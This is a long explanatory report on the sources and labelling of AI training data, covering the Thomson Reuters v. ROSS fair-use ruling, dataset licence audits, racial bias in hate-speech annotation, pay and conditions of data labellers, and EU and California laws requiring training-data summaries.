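On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a search engine for legal research. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

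ROSS wanted its software to answer a plain question with the right passage from a court opinion. Anyone can copy court opinions, but the software also needed examples of questions with good and bad answers. ROSS hired LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos of these examples with the help of a subcontractor. Their writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its research service, Westlaw.

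In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. ROSS had used them for much the same purpose as Thomson Reuters and had advertised its product as a rival to Westlaw.

The two sides of the wider debate disagree about how far this reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues the position in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a form of words if there are very few ways to express the idea. Neither reading makes ROSS a direct precedent for chatbots, because ROSS's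 software only returned existing passages and, as Montgomery-Reeves points out, was not generative. Alsup had already declined to follow the lower court's ROSS decision for that reason.

A lower-court judge found proof of copying in the training data itself. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the matching memo questions and the original court opinions. For 2,243 of the headnotes, he thought the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. On appeal, ROSS did not dispute that it was responsible for its contractors' actions. A developer that buys training data therefore has good reason to ask how the supplier made it.

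### What hosting sites report about licences

Developers who want to stay within the law usually start with a dataset's licence, the terms on which a rights holder permits its use. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, checked how reliable licence information is by tracing the 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained language model to follow instructions.

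For each dataset, the team gathered every licence mentioned on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a site that linked papers to their software), and in the dataset's own paper. They then looked for a licence that the creators had applied to the data rather than to the software released with it. They noted whether its terms allowed commercial use, required credit, and required adapted versions to carry the same licence.

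The three sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After the search, the team still had none for 31%, so more than half of the missing licences existed somewhere. The team also reports that the sites made the terms look too permissive for 16% to 29% of datasets. Most of those cases are omissions, because the figure includes restricted datasets for which a site gave no licence. The paper's counts allow a closer look at the 432 datasets that the team judged to be for non-commercial or academic use only:

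| Site | Said commercial use was allowed | Gave no licence | Said use was restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 58 | 374 | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| Papers with Code | 7 | 256 | 169 |

A careful developer who finds no licence at least knows to look further. The 122 datasets on Hugging Face are more dangerous, because a developer who checked would have found a clearly stated but wrong licence. Mahari and colleagues think uploaders often applied the software's licence to the data.

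The number 432 depends on the team's debatable choice to count OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Many of the datasets contain text from OpenAI's models, and the terms forbid using that text to build competing models. But the terms are a contract, which may not bind people who never agreed to it. The audit also records what the creators of each dataset permit, and they may not own the text. If the creators of BookCorpus had attached a licence, it would not have given anyone the right to copy the novels.

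Missing licences were becoming less common. Before 2022 at least half of the datasets had no licence, compared with 12% of those from 2023. But 61% of the 2023 datasets restricted commercial use, up from an average of 20% in earlier years, so mistakes about licences now matter more.

### One dataset, three licences

Suppose a company wants to train a customer-service chatbot on a dataset of 100,000 entries that somebody has compiled from three sources:

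| Source | Entries | Commercial use allowed? | Credit required? | Same licence required for adapted versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia passages | 50,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exam questions | 30,000 | No | Yes | No |
| Forum posts with no licence | 20,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

When a dataset has several licences, Mahari and colleagues apply the strictest answer in each column. The whole dataset then requires credit, any adaptation must keep the same licence, and only non-commercial use is allowed, so the company cannot use it.

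Even this cautious rule does not fully work. If the compiler blends the passages and questions into new entries, the encyclopedia's terms require those entries to carry a licence that allows commercial use, and the exam board's terms forbid such a licence. No single licence satisfies both, so the compiler would have to keep the sources apart and license each separately.

If every entry names its source, the company can keep the 50,000 encyclopedia passages and delete the rest. If the entries are mixed together without labels, it must discard all 100,000 or risk using them all. If the uploader has put the software's permissive licence on the page, the company will use everything in good faith, including 30,000 questions whose owner had refused permission. The forum posts are a matter of judgement. Mahari and colleagues argue that developers can often treat a dataset without a licence as open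 to commercial use, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. A more cautious lawyer would reply that copyright protects a post even if its author says nothing about it.

If Alsup is right about training, an American company may not need a licence to train on copies it obtained lawfully. It would still need one to publish most datasets of other people's text, and other countries have different rules.

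Real mixtures can contain hundreds of datasets, so the team wrote software that automatically compiles their sources and licences into a "data provenance card". Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because the answers require thought, but this objection applies less to licences, which only need to be copied correctly.

### Why write down something that can be used against you?

An accurate record of sources can become evidence against whoever wrote it. Mahari and colleagues name growing copyright scrutiny as one reason developers publish fewer datasheets and withhold their training sources. Anthropic's experience supports this explanation. Its catalogues helped the authors who sued it identify nearly half a million works, while the poor records that came with Books3 kept that collection out of the class action.

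A record can also increase the damages for each work, because American courts may award more if the infringer knew that the copying was illegal. The notice to authors in the Anthropic case gave a range of $200 to $150,000 per work. For 482,460 works, damages would total $362 million at $750 each and $72 billion at the maximum. A company lawyer who reads those figures may well advise engineers to describe the data only as "publicly available books".

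Being vague about training data can also hurt a company in court. Fair use is a defence, so the company that relies on it has to prove the facts. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet showing which data went into which model, then withdrew it. Alsup ruled that any gaps this left would count against Anthropic. Anthropic still won on training, so the gaps did it little harm, but a company with a weaker defence might lose because it could not show what it had used.

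A firm also cannot easily do without records of its training data. Anthropic needed its catalogues to avoid training on duplicates, which BookCorpus's users had missed. It could keep the catalogues from the public, but not from a court that ordered it to hand them over. Secrecy therefore protects a company mainly against people who do not yet know they have a claim. Laws that require some developers to publish a summary of their training data are meant to reduce that protection.

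Records help companies that have obtained their data lawfully. Anthropic could defend its scanned books because both sides agreed that it had paid for the printed copies. Developers with something to hide have the strongest incentive to stay silent, and their datasets most need documentation, so voluntary datasheets are unlikely to solve this problem.

### The Common Pile

Another answer is to use only text whose sources a developer can safely publish. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) present eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, court decisions and books old enough to be out of copyright. EleutherAI, which had released the Pile, helped produce the dataset. The team accepted only text that was out of copyright or that anyone may use, change and share for any purpose. In the chatbot example, only the encyclopedia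 passages would qualify.

Checking the licences took a lot of work because many are false. Somebody may republish a protected work under a licence they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. They therefore left out entire sources they could not trust, including a Kaggle dataset of posts from the discussion site Hacker News. They also searched 52 Common Crawl archives for pages with an open licence. On some of these pages the licence covered only a photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept those where it covered everything. They could not rely on the open licences of large web collections such as FineWeb either, because these cover the collection and not the documents in it.

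To test the result, the team trained two language models with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computing power. This is good evidence that developers could have built a small model of 2023 quality without copying anyone's work against their wishes. It does not show that they could build today's best models this way, because those are far more capable and the supply of open text is limited.

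Anthropic's experience suggests that modern books improve a model's performance. When the company stopped training on pirated copies, its models took a "performance hit", according to a quotation in the class certification order, and it set out to buy books of the same quality. A rich company can do this, but a university group could not buy and scan millions of books, or legally share the scans if it did.

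An open licence is also weaker than consent because, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge, people who chose one may never have thought about language models. Many of these licences require credit. This is simple to give when sharing the dataset but much harder when a model answers a question, because researchers are still working out how to trace an answer to the texts that influenced it.

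## Labels for offensive language: who the annotators are and how they work

Unlike writers, who can put a name and a licence on their text, the annotators who label it usually stay anonymous, although models learn from their judgements too. Their influence is easiest to see with offensive language, because people disagree about what is offensive. Annotators also have to read a lot of it to label it. Developers use the labels to train software that removes abuse from social media, chatbots' answers and other models' training data.

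### Tweets in African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets that online workers had labelled. The first has 24,783 tweets, which its makers found by searching for terms from a database of hate speech. Workers labelled each one as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The second has 99,996 tweets, each labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none.

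Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with the program that Dodge and colleagues later used on C4's web pages. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35).

The correlation does not prove that the annotators were wrong. A search for slurs may return a different selection of tweets in each dialect, and Sap and colleagues assume without testing that tweets are, on average, equally toxic in each dialect. But they give examples of toxicity scores that are hard to defend. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

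The team then trained a model on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen:

| Training data | Dialect of the test tweets | Accuracy | False alarms: tweets without the label "offensive" (first collection) or "abusive" (second) that the model gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| First collection | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
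| Second collection | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Second collection | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The first model was more accurate on African American English than on White-aligned English, yet it raised a false alarm on nearly half of the African American English tweets that annotators had not called offensive. Both can be true only if there were very few such tweets. The model was wrong about 5.7% of all tweets in the dialect, so the tweets without the label can have made up at most

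5.7% ÷ 46.3% = 12%.

Annotators had therefore labelled at least 88% of the dialect's test tweets offensive, compared with 77% of the whole collection. A model could score well by treating the dialect itself as offensive, so the dialect is a shortcut, like the side marker on an X-ray. The model also went further than the annotators, flagging many tweets that they had accepted.

The bias carried over to other tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the first model rated tweets in African American English 39% likely to be offensive on average, and tweets in White-aligned English 19%. The gap was smaller, 20% against 14%, when the team compared users by self-reported race, probably because many African Americans do not always tweet in the dialect. A platform that relied on these scores would remove harmless posts by Black users more often than harmless posts by white users, though the team did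 not study deletions on a live platform.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues then tested whether context would change the labels. They took 1,351 tweets and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether each one was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged every tweet. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was:

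| What the workers considered | Could offend anyone | Offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of context significantly reduced the ratings for offence to anyone, but only the prompt about race significantly reduced the ratings for offence to the workers themselves.

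The lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. In addition, 75% of the workers were white, and the team did not compare the workers' answers with those of a separate group of dialect speakers. The experiment does show that a label depends on what annotators see and are asked to consider. A datasheet with only the description "crowdworkers labelled the tweets" omits details that can change about one "yes" in four.

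### When a majority outvotes a group

Annotators' own backgrounds matter too. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, cite a 2023 study by Pei and Jurgens in which demographic differences affected judgements of offensiveness, and a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues in which social and political attitudes affected judgements of sexism. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.)

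Demographic categories do not capture all of an annotator's relevant experience. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, describe a project on tweets by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Annotators with ties to the community read the tweets very differently from graduate students in social work, even though the students had been trained for the task. Expertise can also mislead annotators, as in another study they cite, where medical experts were more likely than laypeople to say that a text stated a medical fact when it did not, because the experts already knew the fact was true.

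Dataset makers often collect several votes on each item and keep only the majority's answer. An invented example shows how this can erase a group's judgement. Suppose that 100 tweets are in a dialect that one annotator in five speaks. Speakers of the dialect find none of the tweets offensive, while each of the other annotators calls any given tweet offensive 80% of the time. Five people judge each tweet, one speaker and four others, and three votes are enough for the label "offensive". The speaker always votes no, so the label needs at least three of the other four votes. The chance of that is

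0.8<sup>4</sup> + 4 × 0.8<sup>3</sup> × 0.2 = 82%.

About 82 of the 100 tweets get the label, although everyone who speaks the dialect agrees that none of them deserves it.

Collecting more votes makes this worse. With 50 annotators per tweet in the same proportions, about 99 of the tweets would get the label. Extra votes helped with ImageNet because they averaged out chance differences between workers, but here the two groups consistently disagree. Publishing the average vote would not reveal this disagreement, because 64% "offensive" could also describe borderline tweets that every annotator is unsure about.

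Readers can see disagreement among annotators only if the dataset's makers publish the individual votes and some information about who cast them. Even then, a platform would have to decide which posts to remove. Speakers of a dialect seem the best judges of a joke between them, because they are its audience. A minority's judgement of a slur aimed at it matters because its members bear the harm. A majority vote among whoever took the job doesn't show how either group judged the post.

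### What researchers report about annotators

Most researchers publish too little detail for readers to check any of this. Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, read 164 papers on machine learning with Twitter data, 74 of which used new human labels. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, did the same with 200 papers from many disciplines, 45 of which used new human labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract similar information about 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology, published from 2018 to 2025.

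| Study | Sample | Said who the annotators were | Described their training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, first study | 74 papers using Twitter data | 76% | 15% |
| Geiger and colleagues, second study | 45 papers from many disciplines | 58% | 16% |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 2,667 tasks in language research | 90% | 19% |

The 90% is probably too high for the field as a whole. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "annotator", which favours researchers who pay attention to labelling. In a check against 72 hand-coded tasks, the language model also matched the human answer about where annotators came from only 59% of the time. It matched the human answer about training 88% of the time, so the low figure in the last column is more reliable.

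Papers that don't mention training may still have trained their annotators, and Geiger and colleagues point out that many tasks need little training. But instructions matter when labelling offensive language, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers on hate speech, bias and similar subjects did not report more overall than other papers. Reporting had been improving since 2018, but it did not clearly jump when the field's main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

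Papers reported pay less often than any other detail. Eleven papers in the first Geiger study used crowdworkers, who do small tasks through an online platform, and none reported what the workers earned. None of the 45 papers in the second study reported paying annotators. Thirty-one gave no information about compensation, and in the other 14 the annotators were the papers' own authors or unpaid volunteers.

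Language models now do some of this work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €6,300 of staff time coding papers by hand, or just over €100 for each of the 61 they started with. The language model processed 1,995 papers for €8,300, or about €4 each. Using a model avoids the wages and counselling that human annotators need, but the model may repeat the biases of the labels it was trained on. The team wants researchers who use a model to report its exact version, their prompts and how they checked the answers.

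### Labelling abuse for OpenAI

The best-known account of this work is a TIME magazine investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). It describes how OpenAI built a detector for toxic text that became part of ChatGPT. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data. About three dozen workers in Kenya read descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, some extremely graphic.

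Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and examined payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents. Sama disputed much of what the workers told him:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages to label in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

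At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its buildings, benefits and supervisors.

The number of passages affects both the workers and the labels. At 150 to 250 per shift, a worker has two to four minutes for each; at Sama's figure of 70, a worker would have nearly eight. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, and reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

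All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read. Four anonymous interviews cannot show how many of the three dozen workers suffered lasting harm, but the accounts are consistent. Sama also paid a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was so explicit, so it knew the work was unpleasant.

OpenAI replied that classifying harmful text was a necessary step in keeping it out of training data and chatbots. This is a serious argument, because the detector spares many users from material that a few people had to read, but it does not explain why those people earned so little. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. It also said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse tasks without penalty, and that there were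 limits on their exposure.

Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. It had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate pilot project, and said it pulled out after OpenAI sent instructions that mentioned illegal categories. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that employees also heard the decision was due to bad publicity from an earlier TIME investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

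Stopping the work protected the labellers from further exposure but cost them money. Most moved to other projects and lost the $70 bonus, nearly 30% of their basic monthly income of about $240. Others lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that the job had been a way to provide for their families.

### Crowdwork and collective action

The Kenyan labellers had an employer, a monthly salary and at least some access to counselling. Crowdworkers often have none of these. Díaz and colleagues collected studies of crowdworkers' pay, all published by 2021 and mostly about Amazon Mechanical Turk. Median pay was about $2 an hour, and 4% of workers earned more than $7.25, the American federal minimum wage. That minimum did not apply because the workers were independent contractors. In one survey, workers spent 18 unpaid minutes, partly looking for tasks, for every hour of paid work.

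In the same survey, 94% of workers said that a client had rejected their work or refused to pay for it. Some platforms let clients keep the labels anyway. The threat of rejection may also distort the labels, because workers who are unsure tend to guess what the client wants instead of giving their own judgement. Someone who thinks a tweet is harmless, but expects the client to disagree, has a financial reason to call it offensive. Poor working conditions can therefore hide disagreement among annotators that researchers need to know about.

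Workers have organised in response. Those on Mechanical Turk have reviewed clients through Turkopticon, a browser add-on, and planned joint campaigns on Dynamo, a website. Both tools are independent of the platform. In Kenya, TIME's investigation of the Facebook moderators led to a lawsuit against Facebook and a successful vote to unionise, according to CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*.

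### What CrowdWorkSheets asks

Díaz and colleagues propose CrowdWorkSheets, a form with 25 questions covering a labelling project from start to finish. Dataset makers first give their exact instructions, explain which parts of the task are subjective, and say whether they warned annotators of any risks. They then describe how they chose the annotators and whether these include members of the communities that a model trained on the data may affect. Questions about the platform cover pay and how annotators could ask for help. The last two groups of questions cover how the makers turned individual votes into final labels, whether they looked for patterns in the disagreement, and whether annotators can later withdraw their answers.

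Díaz and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, illustrate the form with an invented project to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. It pays $6.25 for a batch of 40 tweets that should take 15 minutes, or $25 an hour. If five people labelled each tweet, the wages would come to

20,000 × 5 ÷ 40 × $6.25 = $15,625.

At the median of $2 an hour, the same work would cost $1,250. A research group could often afford the difference, but a company that needs millions of labels has a strong incentive to pay less.

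A well-meant quality check can also go wrong in the invented project. The researchers pick several tweets they consider unambiguously toxic and exclude any annotator who disagrees. This removes annotators who are careless or enjoy hateful content. But if the researchers misread a reclaimed slur, it will also remove speakers of the dialect before they can vote. The researchers would at least disclose the rule on the form, which includes a question about how they screened out perspectives they thought harmful.

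### Better labels or better conditions?

Completing a CrowdWorkSheet would probably improve the labels. Sap and colleagues changed their annotators' answers just by adding context, so a researcher who has to write down the instructions and the subjective parts of the task has a chance to fix them before annotation begins. Later users of the dataset could also see whose judgements they were relying on.

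The case that the form would improve working conditions is weaker. Díaz and colleagues report no test of it on a real project. Disclosing pay could embarrass a company into paying more, or let a journal refuse papers based on badly paid work. Neither will happen if the company keeps its dataset private, as OpenAI did, or leaves the question about pay blank. Most of the papers that Geiger and colleagues checked for pay did not report it.

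It also matters who fills in the form. OpenAI says it believed that annotators had individual counselling and could refuse tasks, so if it had completed a form in 2021, it could have written this in good faith. The workers told Perrigo otherwise. The form could therefore have been wrong without its readers knowing. The dispute came to light through payslips, contracts and interviews. A form that annotators could complete separately, or at least correct, would be more useful than one that only the client signs. Turkopticon already works on this principle, since workers write the reviews.

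Even accurate information does not give a worker the power to turn down a bad job. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation and argue that documentation tools put the work on individuals when institutions need to change. A buyer could, for example, write minimum pay, daily limits on exposure and access to counselling into its contract, and have someone independent ask the workers whether the supplier complies. The record would then help enforce these commitments instead of only describing working conditions.

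### The risk of identifying annotators

Documenting annotators in more detail can also harm them. Sama's three teams had about a dozen people each, so a manager who saw each annotator's age, gender and home region beside their answers could probably recognise most of them, even without names. Perrigo's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. An annotator's answers may also reveal political or religious views, or a history of abuse.

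Kunilovskaya and colleagues want researchers who study subjective language to report annotators' age, gender, nationality and political orientation where relevant, but not to collect sensitive details that are unnecessary or unsafe to collect. They published separate totals for the gender and academic rank of their own 12 annotators and a list of home countries, without combining these details into individual profiles.

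Protecting annotators' identities can take away their right to withdraw. In the invented toxicity project, the researchers group annotators into broad categories and keep no link between a person and their answers. This makes annotators harder to identify, but the researchers cannot tell which answers to delete if someone wants to withdraw. They could let the platform hold the link privately, much as Sony can find and remove a participant's photographs from FHIBE. The annotators would then have to trust the platform, which may also control their access to work.

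Separate totals are safer than individual profiles, but they hide whether one group consistently disagreed with another. Each of the 100 tweets in the example had only one annotator who spoke the dialect, so even breaking down each tweet's votes by group would expose that person's vote. The dataset's makers could instead publish one rate for each group across all the tweets, 0% "offensive" for speakers and 80% for everyone else. That would show the disagreement without attaching a personal profile to every answer.

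## Laws that require summaries of training data

The forms for documenting datasets and labelling are voluntary, so a company can choose to publish nothing about its data. The European Union and California now require some developers to publish a summary of their training data. The EU requirement has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. California's similar requirement has applied since January 2026 to developers of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The best-known developers have published summaries, but most are too vague for an author to find out whether a model was trained on their book.

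### What the EU asks for

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Under Recital 107, a passage that explains the law's aims, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, without being "technically detailed". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers must complete, even for open-source models. The required detail depends on where the data came from:

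| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset, with a link if there is one, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones that are publicly known, and a general description of the others |
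| Websites it crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Its users | Whether it trained on their prompts or on data from its other products, and which products |
| Other AI models' output | The names of models on the market, and information about any others |

Small companies list the top 5% of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. All developers must also describe how they respected website owners' refusals to have their content mined and what they did to remove illegal material.

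The Commission varied the level of detail to protect trade secrets. Developers do not have to list individual works or reveal how much of each source they used. They report the total amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They have to disclose the least about licensed data because the rights holders who signed the agreements already know about them, although an author whose publisher signed one may not.

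The duty applies to models released in the EU from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, but they must explain each gap.

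### What the size rules miss

A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. Suppose a developer's public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens, so the threshold is 300 billion. C4, the filtered web collection, has 156 billion tokens, so the developer would not have to name it. If a book averages 100,000 tokens, the 196,640 pirated books in Books3 come to

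196,640 × 100,000 = 20 billion tokens,

or 0.2% of the total. The five million books that Anthropic took from Library Genesis would come to 500 billion tokens, or 5%. The developer would therefore have to name Library Genesis but not Books3, although both are pirate collections. It would still have to describe the smaller datasets in general terms, and the form suggests mentioning whether they contain copyrighted material.

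The domain list has a similar gap. A large company that crawled a million domains would have to name only 100,000 of them, and the list would probably omit a novelist's 20-page personal website. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but developers may refuse. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* also points out that the form does not define the "size" of scraped content. Measuring it in bytes would favour video sites, while counting tokens would favour text-heavy sites.

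The list also covers only websites crawled by the developer or on its behalf. Pages from Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive, count as a public dataset. A developer that takes a newspaper's articles from Common Crawl must therefore name the archive but does not have to name the newspaper.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can check whether a developer has completed the form properly. It will not check whether the training data included a particular work, so rights holders must pursue that question through mediation or the courts.

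### The first five documents

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for published summaries with search engines and AI search tools, then searched model repositories, company legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them. By 20 January 2026 they had found four summaries from other developers. They also assessed a Microsoft document that resembled the form but did not mention the law.

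The researchers made up to 242 checks on each document. They gave one point for sufficient information, half a point if it was partly sufficient and none if it was missing or unclear. More important questions carried more weight. "Transparency" covered whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covered whether people could obtain and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
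|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft omitted the section on user data from its document. Instead of stating whether it had used public data, the company wrote that it follows the laws on personal information. SpeakLeash lost points for sending readers to other documents for details of its sources.

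A high grade means that a developer completed the form well, not necessarily that it revealed much. Bria could earn an A for usefulness with a short summary because it says it trained only on licensed data, and the form asks very little about such data. The researchers could not compare the answers with the training data, so "correct" has a limited meaning here. One researcher scored each document, and another then checked the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but two independent scorings would have been a stronger test.

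### After enforcement began

In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data, in model cards. This seems to have changed because enforcement was approaching. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the Commission could impose fines. AI Accountability Lab, which also produced the January study, counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August. Its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, including at least one from each of the six companies that had published nothing in January.

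The large companies' summaries score much lower than the best early ones. OpenAI's get C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while Anthropic's mostly get C and D+. Google's get C+ and C, and Mistral's get C for both. Most of the top grades go to small developers such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative, which have an interest in showing that they can train models openly.

In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl but didn't say which version, so readers cannot check which pages it included. The lab also found some summaries only by accident, on pages separate from the rest of a model's documentation.

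In its tally, the lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but do not have one. The judgement is preliminary, and some cases are debatable. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a version of Luna with no significant differences in its data, one summary may be enough.

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name them.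 The AI Accountability Lab says the AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary requirement. No fine over a summary had become public by early December 2026.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could matter more for summaries, because an employee who has seen the training data can report a false answer that an outside reader could not detect.

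### How developers compare

The laws cover only part of what a developer could disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored companies out of 100 on a wider range of subjects, including training data, computing power, and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and newly included companies, but some firms did disclose less. According to Stanford HAI, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released the documents for Gemini 2.5 late. The whole industry was opaque about four subjects, including training data.

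IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. The largest American developers were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead.

A good score on the index does not guarantee that a company has published the summaries the law requires. The AI Accountability Lab could not find summaries for four of IBM's Granite models. It found summaries for two of xAI's models and graded them about the same as those from other large companies. A legal duty may therefore have the most effect on companies that disclose little voluntarily.

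### California's twelve topics

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), applies to generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones. Under California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111*, a developer must post documentation on its website that includes a "high-level summary" of its datasets. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the topics it must cover:

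1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which a range or estimate may be enough
4. the types of data
5. whether any of it is protected by intellectual property rights, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
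9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

AB 2013 has no exemption for small companies. It also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune somebody else's model, as Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) explains. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

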